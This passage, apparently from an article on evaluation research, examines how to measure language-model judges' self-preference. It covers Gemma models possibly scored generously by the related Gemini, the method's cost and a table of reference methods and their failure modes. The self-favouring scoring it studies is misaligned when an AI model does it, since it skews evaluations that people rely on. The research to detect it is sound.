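Bias in the scoring models is another risk. The researchers say they excluded those models' families from the test, but two Gemma models took part, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, one of the scoring models. If Gemini scored Gemma's answers too generously, the method would pair them with answers that were better. A fair judge would then prefer the other answer more often, so the Gemma models' self-preference of 15 and 18 points may be an underestimate.

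The method is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Scoring all 2,000 answers cost $77.81, while Yang and colleagues estimate that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

### The references compared

The peer average needs no outside scores when the models already judge one another, but it is the only reference in this table that comes from the judges being tested.

| Reference | What it assumes | How it can fail |
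|---|---|---|
| Human scores in a regression | People rate quality accurately and share the judge's other tastes | Noisy ratings make strong models seem to favour themselves |
| Panel of outside judges | The panel's errors are small or cancel out | A judge that votes at random looks biased if its answers are weak |
| Another model's losing answer | Both losing answers are equally bad | One answer may be much worse, or the other model may be a relative of the judge |
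| Checkable answers | The program's criteria capture what matters, and the failures compared are equally hard to spot | Many tasks have no such criteria, and strong models' failures may be subtler |
| Pairs of equal quality | Answers with nearly equal scores are equally good | Noisy scores hide real differences, and a general taste for some style counts as self-preference |
| Peer average | Peers' errors about the model average to zero | Peers may share errors, know less than the judge, belong to its family or favour themselves |
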